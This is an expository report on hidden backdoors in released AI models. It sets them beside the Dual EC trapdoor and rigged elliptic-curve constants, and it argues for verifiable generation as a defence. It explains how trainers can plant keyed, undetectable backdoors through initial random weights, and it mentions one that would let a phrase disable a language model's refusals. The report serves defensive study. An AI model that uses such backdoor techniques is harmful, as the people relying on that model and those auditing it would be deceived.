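# Verifiable generation as a defence against hidden trapdoors in released AI models

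## Trapdoors in AI models and two ways of checking for them

A trapdoor in an AI model is a hidden property that only the holder of a secret, called the key, can exploit. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a "backdoor". Anyone who trains a model for others to use can plant one, and for some simple kinds of model, cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that no practical examination of the finished model would reveal it. Cryptography has long had the same problem with constants, the fixed numbers in its algorithms, which can conceal a weakness that nobody finds by inspecting them. Cryptographers therefore ask for a public account of where a constant came from, and some designers use nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, which they derive in a way meant to show that they did not choose them for a hidden property. The question is whether the same defence can work for released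 AI models through verifiable generation, which means making a model by a public procedure whose execution others can check.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can confirm that the decisions are accurate on applications it kept out of the training data, but such spot checks reveal little about inputs that rarely occur. Snoogle may have built the classifier so that a slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. An applicant refused at 20,000 dollars might then be approved at 20,013. Snoogle could sell this knowledge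 to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service without lowering the accuracy that the bank measures.

### What a released model contains and how training makes it

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition describes a model as an architecture, a set of parameters that includes the weights, and the code for running it. The architecture specifies how many layers a neural network has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers the network uses in its calculations, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers write the architecture and the code, and other engineers can read both, but a training program produces the weights.

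The program begins by giving every weight a random value, a step known as initialisation. It then shows the network a small batch of examples, measures the error in the network's answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, one step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∇L(wₜ; bₜ)

where wₜ stands for all the weights at step t, bₜ for the batch, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. The Pythia language models, a research family with open data, went through exactly 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences in each batch. The weights that remain after the last step are the product.

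Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, so one can write the whole run as a single function:

weights = T(data, data order, initialisation, settings, code, hardware)

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| Data | The examples from which the model learns |
| Data order | The sequence in which the program groups the examples into batches and shows them to the model |
| Initialisation | The random values that the weights hold before training begins |
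| Settings | Numbers that the engineers choose, such as the step size and the number of steps |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data, define the architecture and carry out the steps |
| Hardware | The processors, whose rounding can differ slightly from one run to the next |

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a more compact version. Its training operator, *T*, takes the starting weights, an ordered sequence of data, a bundle of settings and a term for hardware noise, and returns the next saved set of weights. The settings include the random seeds and, where possible, details of the software and hardware. Because of the noise, the same starting weights, data and settings can give slightly different results, so *T* is not quite a function of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large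 training runs, accordingly describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings, the seed and the data sequence.

A seed is the short number from which a program derives all its pseudorandom choices. The same seed always gives the same choices, so a developer who publishes it lets others regenerate millions of "random" starting values. In the experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the only randomness in a run came from two seeds, one for the initialisation and one for the data order. For a model with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the final error across runs was 0.0082 when both seeds changed, 0.0076 when only the initialisation seed changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order seed changed. These are rough estimates because each comes from only five runs, but changing either seed alone seems to produce most of the variation.

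Changing the seed affects a model's individual answers more than its average accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, 45 runs in all, keeping the data, code and settings the same. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on particular multiple-choice questions was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Honest training can therefore produce many models that are about equally good but give different answers in individual cases. If a bank trained its own loan classifier with another seed and it disagreed with Snoogle's on some applications, the bank could not tell from this whether Snoogle's had been tampered with. Whoever picks the seed also picks which of these models the public receives.

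A dishonest developer could interfere with any input of *T*. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, lists the training data, the randomness (including the order of the data), the training algorithm and the model itself. The later sections discuss these inputs in turn, beginning with the random ones, and also cover edits made to the weights after training.

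The public mostly receives the output of *T* and not its inputs. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language-model releases. It classed 27 as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, and none of these met its criteria for access to the training code or for data that others could replicate. The other 14, classed as open-source or reproducible, all met both criteria, though partly by definition, since access to code and data helped to decide the grouping. Some developers go further. The Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its training code and all its training datasets. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a release that also includes the data order and 386 saved states from the training runs, and outsiders can resume training from any of these states.

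### Trapdoors, keys and ordinary flaws

Goldwasser and colleagues define a trapdoor as a pair of algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, is a training procedure that returns a classifier together with a key. The other, Activate, takes any input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ, and the classifier's decision on x′ is the opposite of its decision on x.

In the loan example, x is the original application, x′ is the "cleaned" one, and γ limits how much the applicant has to alter. For models that return a score instead of a yes or no, the definition lets the key holder choose which extreme the score should approach.

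A trapdoor can do more than flip a decision. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies keys that make a model treat two very different inputs as almost identical, which could let someone get a forbidden item past a filter. In a language model, a trapdoor could hypothetically let a phrase switch off the model's refusals.

Ordinary models also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Researchers have repeatedly found that small, well-chosen changes to an input can make a classifier err; they call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues explain, using geometric results, why some of these errors are unavoidable. A typical input with d coordinates lies within roughly √d of the boundary where the decision changes. A planted trapdoor can work with a far smaller change, of about d to the power ε, where ε is a small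 positive number. With 10,000 coordinates and an ε of one quarter, these distances are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

The more important difference is who can use the weakness. Anyone with enough skill and access can look for adversarial examples, including the bank's own testers, who can then report or repair what they find. A trapdoor gives an advantage to the people who hold its key. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage for their own kind of trapdoor. They take the smallest distance that any efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs of two different inputs, and divide it by the largest distance that the key holder ever gets. A ratio above 1 means that the key holder always gets a closer match than any efficient outsider can.

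Using a trapdoor can still reveal its secret. The bank's staff might, for example, collect several cleaned applications along with the originals. Goldwasser and colleagues call a trapdoor non-replicable if such examples do not help an outsider produce new ones. Some trapdoors lack this property. If the alteration is the same for every input, a single example reveals the key.

### What an examiner can see and compute

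To say precisely that a trapdoor is undetectable, cryptographers imagine a test. An examiner receives either a model from an honest training procedure or one from Backdoor, and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "clean". Write A for the examiner, H for the honest model and B for the model with the trapdoor. The examiner's advantage is

|Pr[A(H) = 1] − Pr[A(B) = 1]|

An examiner who raises the alarm equally often for honest and trapdoored models has an advantage of zero and has learned nothing, however thorough the work. The comparison always requires a stated honest procedure, H. If the bank never settled how Snoogle should train the classifier, there is no H to compare with. Accuracy tests cannot reveal an undetectable trapdoor, because a trapdoored model that was noticeably less accurate than an honest one would be detectable by definition.

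The difficulty of the test depends on how much access the examiner has to the model. With black-box access, the examiner can only submit inputs and observe outputs, like a bank that sends applications to Snoogle's server and gets decisions back. With white-box access, the examiner receives the complete description of the model, like a bank that has the training data and the file with every weight. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that white-box undetectability is the stricter property because an examiner with the file can run every query an outsider could and also study the internals. A white-box undetectable trapdoor is therefore also black-box undetectable, but many black-box undetectable trapdoors would be obvious to anyone who opened the file.

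Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links each of the two kinds of access to a reason for outsourcing training. A company without machine-learning experts hands over its data, accepts whatever kind of network comes back, and tests it on new cases. A company that has the experts but lacks the computers can specify the architecture and training procedure, then examine the resulting network closely. With open-weight models, the public is somewhere between these two positions, because anyone can inspect the weights but few outsiders know what procedure should have produced them.

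A trapdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the examiner's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. A trapdoor may be computationally undetectable even if trying every possible key would expose it, because that search could take longer than the age of the universe. Guarantees of this type, like most modern encryption, rely on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

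A trapdoor is statistically undetectable if the two training procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, so that no examiner does well, however slow or powerful. The usual yardstick is the total variation distance between the distributions. If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are their densities, it equals

½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx

and no examiner's advantage can exceed it. At a distance of 0.01, for example, an examiner with unlimited computers who faces an even chance of either model will guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

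Bogdanov and colleagues' results show that statistical undetectability is not always a stronger guarantee than computational undetectability. Their statistical bound applies to all examiners, including those with unlimited computing power, but it permits a small advantage that is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they give an efficient test that achieves nearly all of it. A computational guarantee leaves efficient examiners with practically no advantage but does not cover unlimited ones.

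In the models they study, an examiner with unlimited time could find the key to an "undetectable" trapdoor by exhaustive search. Finding it would not prove that anyone had planted it, because honest models of the same type also contain such keys. An honest trainer does not know them and has no feasible way to work them out. A dishonest trainer learns the key while making the model, but the finished weights carry almost no trace of that knowledge.

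### Inspection and verifiable generation

Someone can check an AI model for trapdoors by examining the model itself or how it was made. Inspection means examining or testing the model without evidence of how it was made. To rule out trapdoors, an inspector needs a test that honest models pass and trapdoored models fail, including models with trapdoors of unfamiliar design. Inspection requires neither the developer's cooperation nor a record of the model's history. But by definition, no efficient test of the weights can reliably detect a white-box undetectable trapdoor, so the value of inspection depends on which trapdoors developers can build.

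In verifiable generation, the developer instead declares the inputs of *T*, and others check that these inputs lead to the released weights. Choi and colleagues consider only how to prove which data went into a model. They require the checker to accept a true account with high probability and reject a false one with high probability, whatever feasible trick the developer tries. They split the task into checking that training on the declared data could have produced the declared steps, and ensuring that the developer cannot find a second, false history that ends in the same weights.

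A matching training history is not enough, because a developer can forge one by declaring that the "random" initial weights happened to equal the final ones and that training had nothing left to change. The arithmetic is consistent, but the account doesn't explain where the weights came from. The checker therefore also needs evidence about how the initial weights were chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about the bank. Even if Snoogle proved that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the bank would still have to know that the random values were chosen honestly. The bank could supply them itself, demand a proof that Snoogle sampled them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest.

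These remedies suit a bank that knows what it wants and only lacks computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the supplier also contributes the expertise, and they leave it open. In that case the developer both writes and executes the procedure, and the public cannot learn from even a perfect record of the execution why the developer chose that procedure over the many others that would have looked just as reasonable. Cryptographers have faced the same difficulty in the much smaller case of a single published constant.

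## How cryptography checks where a constant came from

The best-known suspect constant is in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), an algorithm that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006 for producing random-looking numbers. Encryption software needs many such numbers, some to use as secret keys and others to send openly over the network. A generator of this kind starts from a small amount of true randomness, holds it as an internal state, and stretches it into a long stream of output. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output, so it must be impossible to work out the state from the output.

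### How Dual EC works

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + ax + b (mod p)

for a large prime p and fixed numbers a and b, together with one extra point that acts as zero. A rule for adding points turns any two of them into a third, and sP means P added to itself s times. A computer can quickly find sP from s and P, even when s has 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to get back from P and sP to s, a task that cryptographers call the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

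The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, and sᵢ for the state after i rounds. Each round consists of a state update and an output step:

sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

rᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢ₊₁Q)

On NIST's P-256 curve, the generator drops the top 16 bits of each r and releases the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes). *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that both steps are hard to reverse. An outsider who sees r₁ would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find s₁.

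But the generator multiplies both points by the same number. It gets the output r₁ from s₁Q and the next state s₂ from s₁P, so someone who can convert multiples of Q into multiples of P does not need s₁ at all. Suppose that an attacker knows a number d with P = dQ and sees the output r₁. The attack has four steps:

1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. Each gives a candidate for the full x-coordinate.
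2. Solve the curve equation for y. About half the candidates have no solution, which leaves about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 points R. One of these is s₁Q, or its mirror image with the same x-coordinate, which works equally well.
3. Multiply each R by d. For the right candidate, dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, so x(dR) is the next state, s₂.
4. Compute the output that each candidate state would produce in the next round, and keep the state whose output matches what the generator really released.

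From then on the attacker can predict the whole stream. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They tried it with points they had made themselves, and *On the Possibility of a Back Door* reports that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment.

A designer can easily make such a pair of points. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on the website that accompanies the *Dual EC* paper, describes the method. The designer chooses a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. Suppose the curve has only 11 points and the designer picks e = 3. Then d is 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. If the secret state is 5, the generator computes its output from 5Q = 15P = 4P. The designer multiplies that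 point by 4 and gets 16P = 5P, the point that yields the next state, without learning that the state was 5.

### Why the points reveal nothing

The number of points on each of NIST's prime curves is prime, so for any two points P and Q other than the zero point, some number d satisfies P = dQ. The concern is whether anyone knows d, because its existence, like that of the keys in the models that Bogdanov and colleagues study, is not evidence of wrongdoing.

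A designer who picks e at random gets a Q that is equally likely to be any point on the curve, and so does an honest designer who picks Q at random. An examiner who looks at Q therefore can't do better than guess which kind of designer produced it.

Shumow and Ferguson said only that outsiders could not tell whether the designer knew d, because the standard did not explain the choice of Q. They did not accuse NIST of planting a trapdoor. NIST acknowledged the same possibility in slides it presented in December 2013. The slides said that Dual EC is secure if someone generated P and Q at random, that a designer can insert a backdoor by the way they generate the points, and that the published points came from the algorithm's designers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service.

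### What happened to the standard

In October 2004, before the standard appeared, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret an attacker needs. Johnson added that a public procedure could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

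Bernstein and colleagues found that Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company, had described the trapdoor and a remedy in a patent application of January 2005. The remedy was to hash an arbitrary string and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. A hash function scrambles its input into a short, random-looking value, so a designer who makes Q this way has no practical way to know d. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered concerns about a trapdoor by saying that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way.

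NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the NSA's points. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and a separate rule barred products that used other points from certification under the government's FIPS 140-2 security standard. Kelsey later said that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used other points. After Shumow and Ferguson's talk, NIST wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers" and would not withdraw the algorithm. NIST could have obtained such evidence only through a leak or a confession.

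In September 2013, the New York Times reported that leaked classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC. It was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. NIST removed the algorithm from its guidance in April 2014.

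That year Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers measured what a holder of the key could do to TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Because they did not know the real d, they replaced the points in four libraries with a pair of their own. A small cluster with 16 processors recovered the state of one BSAFE version in at most about two and a half seconds. Recovering the state of Microsoft's library took at most about three hours with data from only a single connection.

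### Public procedures for choosing a constant

The curves also contain constants that a designer could have deliberately chosen to be weak. Nobody has found a trapdoor in a standard curve, but a designer might know of a weakness that affects a small fraction of all curves and that outsiders have not discovered. The loosest policy is to publish the numbers and let users test them against known attacks. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) cites a French government curve from 2011 and a Chinese one from 2010 that came with no further justification.

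NIST's curves, which it published in 2000, come with a hashed seed. Each has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b over a prime p of m bits, and the designers supplied a 160-bit seed for each. To check b, a user does the following:

1. Treat the seed as a number z, and apply the hash function SHA-1 to z, z + 1 and so on, until there are enough bits.
2. Join the hashes together and keep the last m − 1 bits as a number c.
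3. Confirm that b²c = −27 modulo p.

For P-256, the user needs only two hashes, which give 320 bits, and keeps 255 of them. To generate a curve, the designer runs the procedure forwards, solves for b and tests the resulting curve. If there is no solution or the curve fails a test, the designer starts again with a new seed. Working back from a particular b to a seed is impractical because of SHA-1, so a designer who wanted one exact curve could not have produced a matching seed.

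But a designer may be content with any one of many weak curves, as the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out in 1999 when NIST announced its choices. If one curve in a million had a structure that only the designers could exploit, they could try about a million seeds and publish one that led to such a curve. Scott suggested that they instead take the coefficient b from the digits of π and increase it until the curve passed the tests.

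Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers usually come from constants like π. Aumasson's *Backdoors up my Sleeve* contrasts two NSA designs. SHA-1 contains the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, each multiplied by 2³⁰, while P-256 came from an unexplained 20-byte seed. Most people would find SHA-1's constants more convincing, although nobody has explained why they use 10 instead of 7, the next prime after 5.

Brainpool, a German-led consortium, applied the idea to whole curves in 2005. Its procedure, slightly condensed, is:

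1. Take a 160-bit seed from the hexadecimal digits of e, the base of natural logarithms.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1 and expand the result to the required length. This gives a.
3. Check that −3 = a·u⁴ has a solution u modulo p, which lets software convert the curve into an efficient form. If it has none, add 1 to the seed and return to step 2.
4. Record the seed, add 1 to it, then hash and expand again. This gives b.
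5. Test whether y² = x³ + ax + b meets all the security requirements. If it does not, add 1 to the seed and return to step 2.
6. Record the seed, add 1 to it, and hash and expand a third time. This gives a number t.
7. Find the point P₀ with the smallest x-coordinate, and use tP₀ as the curve's base point.
8. Publish a, b, u, the base point and the three recorded seeds.

Anyone who follows these steps gets the same curve. The designer has no seed to choose, which removes the freedom that Scott complained about. But the designer still chooses the procedure and, because the digits of e are already known, can check which curve each possible procedure produces before choosing one.

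A stricter approach fixes the procedure first and then has several parties contribute the randomness. Each participant picks a random string in private and publishes a commitment, which is a hash that binds them to the string without disclosing it. Once all the commitments are public, everyone reveals their strings, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The participants then combine the strings bit by bit with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If even one participant chose at random and kept the string secret until the others had committed, the combined value is random.

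A known weakness of this protocol is that the last person to reveal can work out the result in advance and refuse to continue if they dislike it. If the group's rule is to leave out any missing string and carry on, k colluding participants who wait until last can choose among up to 2ᵏ results, one for each combination of strings they might withhold. Designers can reduce this freedom with penalties or a different source, such as a randomness beacon, which is a public service that publishes unpredictable random values.

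### How a designer can rig a public procedure

*How to manipulate curve standards* gives mock advice to a saboteur named Jerry, who knows of a weakness in a fraction ε of the curves that pass all public tests. The paper models the public as a function A that takes a curve, a base point and any supporting data, such as a seed, and returns 1 if people would accept them. Jerry wins by finding a weak curve for which A returns 1. The system's security thus depends on everything people would have accepted, not just the procedure Jerry publishes.

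The researchers had their programs look for curves with a visible pattern, usually the hexadecimal string BADA55, as a stand-in for a real weakness, which would be invisible in practice. For the loosest policy, where the public sees only the numbers, they started with a value of b that repeated the pattern many times and kept adding 1 until a curve passed the tests. After 1,131 increments, which took 78 minutes on a single processor core, they found BADA55-R-256, whose b still contained most of the pattern.

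Deriving a constant from a hashed seed makes it harder to rig, but not hard enough to prevent it. For BADA55-VR-256, Bernstein and colleagues wanted a constant b that began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 2³² tries. They also required the curve to pass a strict set of tests that only about one random curve in 2¹⁵ passes, so they could expect to need about 2⁴⁷ seeds, or 140 trillion. Their 41 graphics cards could each hash 170 million seeds a second, which is fast enough to try that many in about five and a half hours. They found the curve within 7 hours.

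They changed NIST's verification routine in two ways that made their search faster. They replaced SHA-1 with Keccak, the winner of a public competition for a newer hash function, and replaced the relation b²c = −27 with b = c. A reader would probably take both changes for improvements, since Keccak is more secure and the new relation is simpler. NIST had never justified its own relation, and Brainpool had already used a different one, so there was little reason to object.

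For natural constants, the researchers searched through procedures instead of seeds. They listed choices that a designer could defend in a sentence or two:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from 17 constants such as π, √2 and cos(1) and simple transformations of them | 73 |
| Variant of the Keccak hash function | 10 |
| Length of the seed | 6 |
| Order in which the computer stores the bytes | 2 |
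| Length of the counter that changes the seed | 5 |
| Position of the counter, at the start or the end | 2 |
| Cutting the constant to length or rounding it | 2 |
| Order of a and b, and how the counter changes between them | 8 |

These multiply to give 1,401,600 procedures, most of them different. The researchers looked for one whose first acceptable curve had the string BADA55 anywhere in the value of *a*, which has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁶. They found several after a few hours on a cluster and published the nicest as BADA55-VPR-224.

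Its procedure sounds reasonable, and a reader who sees only that procedure has no sign that its author rejected a great many others. The seed is a 32-bit counter followed by the digits of cos(1). Hashing the seed gives a, and hashing it with every bit flipped gives b. The counter goes up until the curve passes the tests, which first happens at 184. In the mock justification, cos(1) keeps the design independent of earlier ones, because Brainpool had already used e and π and the older hash function MD5 had used sin(1). Flipping the bits supposedly "ensures maximal difference" between a and b.

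Aumasson independently did a similar exercise for sets of four 32-bit constants. He combined 1,728 seeds, 8 ways of encoding them, 72 hash functions and 2 ways of decoding the result, and got 1,990,656 candidates. He concedes that some of the choices look odd, but thinks most people would give the designer the benefit of the doubt. The exact totals depend on such judgements. Bernstein and colleagues based theirs partly on surveys they call small and unscientific, and left out many options that a bolder designer might have tried.

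### The chance of success

Grinding means trying many seeds or procedures in private and publishing only one that has the wanted property. The designer's selection freedom is the number of options, N, that the public would have accepted. It can be expressed in bits, where k bits means N = 2ᵏ.

Suppose that each option leads to a constant which has the wanted property with probability ε, independently of the others. One option fails with probability 1 − ε, and all N fail with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

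1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

This probability is in general close to 1 − e^(−Nε), which is about Nε when Nε is much smaller than 1. Nε is the number of suitable options the designer can expect to find.

In the search for BADA55-VPR-224, for example, the researchers tried at most 8,000 counter values for each procedure, so many procedures never reached an acceptable curve. They expected about 2¹⁸ = 262,144 acceptable curves overall. The string BADA55 has six hexadecimal digits, or 24 bits, and could begin at about 200 places in a, so ε is about 200/2²⁴, or 0.000012. Then Nε is about 3.1 and the chance of at least one success is about 96%, which fits the several examples they found. With only 1,000 acceptable curves, Nε would have been 0.012, and the search would have had about a 99% chance of failing.

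If a designer has k bits of freedom and a property occurs once in 2ʲ cases, the formula gives a chance of about 2ᵏ⁻ʲ of finding a constant with that property when k is well below j. In that range, each extra yes-or-no choice that the public leaves to the designer doubles the chance. A designer with 1,401,600 acceptable constants has a 75% chance of finding one with a one-in-a-million weakness. With Aumasson's count, the chance would be 86%.

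These figures apply only if the designer can try every option and recognise the property when it appears. For curves, most trials take little computation because a fast first check eliminates nearly all candidates. If each trial were a complete training run, the cost could stop the designer long before they ran out of options the public would accept.

### What the NIST seeds turned out to be

For 26 years, outsiders could not tell how much freedom the designers of NIST's curves had used in choosing them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. The most popular story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgotten the exact words. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used its AI model Claude to find the seeds' origin, which was much more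 mundane than that story.

The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number function on Unix computers. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how the program worked. It gave drand48 the current time in seconds, drew 20 bytes at a time, and tried each group as a seed until one produced a valid curve. The seed for P-256 is the 1,842nd group drawn when the program starts at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. A 160-bit seed has far too many possible values for such a small search to match it by chance.

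About half of the seeds that should have passed never became published curves, including an earlier one from the same run as P-256. Valsorda suggests a bug or some extra use of random numbers, but has found no explanation that fits. Some selection is therefore possible, and he allows for it. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 63 million options, or 26 bits), and then any of the first 16 valid curves (another 4 bits), it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom.

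That is enough to rule out the most specific accusation against the curves. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a way to pick a curve from a hypothetical small class of weak ones, but it needed about 70 bits of freedom. Scott's worry from 1999 is harder to dismiss on this basis alone. If one curve in a million were weak, a designer who could test all 2³⁰ available curves would expect to find about a thousand weak ones. The better argument against it comes from the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who consider it implausible that decades of public research would have missed such a common weakness. Knowing where the curves came from therefore narrows the list of possible weaknesses, and cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, has to address the rest.

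A designer can also choose a constant by a procedure that gives a saboteur few choices to exploit. *How to manipulate curve standards* cites Curve25519 as an example. Bernstein, its designer, chose a prime just below a power of two and then the smallest coefficient that met his stated requirements. He also co-wrote the paper, so he has an interest in the comparison. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, which is compatible with the paper's point because a curve can have an unclear origin and still be good to use.

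### The conditions for a convincing public procedure

The defence rests on five conditions, and they can be applied to a model's training run as well as to a constant.

1. The inputs are few and public. To check P-256, a user needs a 20-byte seed, a prime and a short set of instructions. Each additional input is another place where the designer may have made a choice, and someone has to ask where it came from.

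2. Recomputation is cheap and exact. Checking b takes two hashes and a little arithmetic, and every computer should get the same answer down to the last bit. A single wrong bit is then proof that something is amiss. If honest computers could disagree slightly, the checker would need to allow some difference, and a dishonest designer could hide changes within that allowance.

3. A random output is safe except with tiny probability. A public procedure can show that nobody chose the constant, but an unlucky random choice may still be a bad one. The points in Dual EC meet this condition very well, because a person who tried to guess d for a random Q would have about one chance in 2²⁵⁶. Random curves meet it only after testing. In the BADA55 experiments, about 1 in 111 passed the standard tests, and even these would carry the unknown risk ε. If a quarter of them had a hidden weakness, an entirely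 honest procedure would select a weak curve a quarter of the time.

4. The designer has little selection freedom. The chance of successful grinding is small only if Nε is well below 1, where N includes every seed and procedure that the public would have accepted. Publishing the procedure before the random input exists is the most effective way to reduce N, because the designer can no longer compare results before choosing.

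5. Nobody changes the constant after its generation. The researchers who attacked TLS showed how easily this can go wrong, since they swapped the points in finished software and it went on working. The software around the constant matters as well. In the 2006 version of Dual EC, a program could mix fresh input into the state between requests, which often stopped the attack even for someone who knew d. A revision in March 2007 added one more state update at the end of each request, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. The points stayed the same, but the extra step let a holder of d recover the state again.

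## Trapdoors planted through the initial random weights

A trainer can build a close equivalent of the point Q in Dual EC by changing only how the initial random weights are generated, leaving the data and the learning procedure unaltered. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works for networks that learn from fixed random features. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published another construction, which can give the key holder a far larger advantage over outsiders. In both cases the trainer picks a secret vector first and then draws weights to fit it, just as a designer of Dual EC could pick e first and publish Q = eP.

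### A key that reverses every feature

Goldwasser and colleagues' construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has two layers. The first turns the input into m numbers called features, and its weights keep their random initial values throughout. Training adjusts only the second layer, which adds up the features and takes the sign of the total as its decision:

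h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x))

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random weights from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The product gᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the wᵢ are the weights that training adjusts. The method became popular because it uses an ordinary linear classifier to approximate a type that takes more computation.

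Suppose the bank tells Snoogle to use this method on the bank's own data. Snoogle chooses a key s, also a list of d numbers, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. Everything else follows the bank's instructions. To change a decision, Snoogle adds the key to the application, so that x′ = x + s, and each feature becomes

φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + 2π(gᵢ · s)) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

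The function cos(2πt) repeats whenever t increases by 1, so adding 2.5 to t moves it through two and a half cycles. The extra half cycle reverses its sign.

In a very small example network, the inputs are pairs of numbers, the key is s = (3, 1), and the two features have g₁ = (0.5, 1), g₂ = (−0.2, 0.1) and both bᵢ equal to 0. The dot products of g₁ and g₂ with the key are 2.5 and −0.5. For the input (0.2, 0.1), the features are 0.31 and 0.98. For the input plus the key, (3.2, 1.1), they are −0.31 and −0.98. The weighted sum of the features therefore changes sign whatever values training gives to w₁ and w₂, so Snoogle can let an entirely honest program learn these weights.

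In practice the products are only close to half-integers. If each is within τ of a half-integer, the total can be off by an amount proportional to √m · τ, and the decision may not flip if the original total was close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the trained classifier keeps its totals some distance from zero, and they choose τ small enough that the error stays below that distance.

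Only k of the key's d entries need to be nonzero, where k can be any small power of d, and the key's Euclidean length is 2√k. With 10,000 input numbers and k = 10, the key changes ten of them and has a length of about 6.3. Collins and colleagues point out that the altered input still has to make sense, which is easier to arrange for pixel values or sensor readings than for an applicant's age.

### Why detection would break a lattice assumption

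Snoogle still has to draw the gᵢ in such a way that nobody can see the pattern. For this, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna and three co-authors introduced. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of k numbers from the standard normal distribution. In one version of the problem, z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. In the other,

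z = γ(y · u) + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a number no smaller than 2√k, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the part after the decimal point remains. The solver has to work out which version the pairs come from. In the second version, y and z each look random when taken alone, and the relation between them is plain only to someone who knows u.

To get weights for the trapdoor, Snoogle keeps only the lists y whose z is close to ½. With s = γu as the key, y · s is close to a half-integer for every remaining y. Snoogle uses these lists for the k coordinates that the key applies to and fills the other coordinates with ordinary random numbers.

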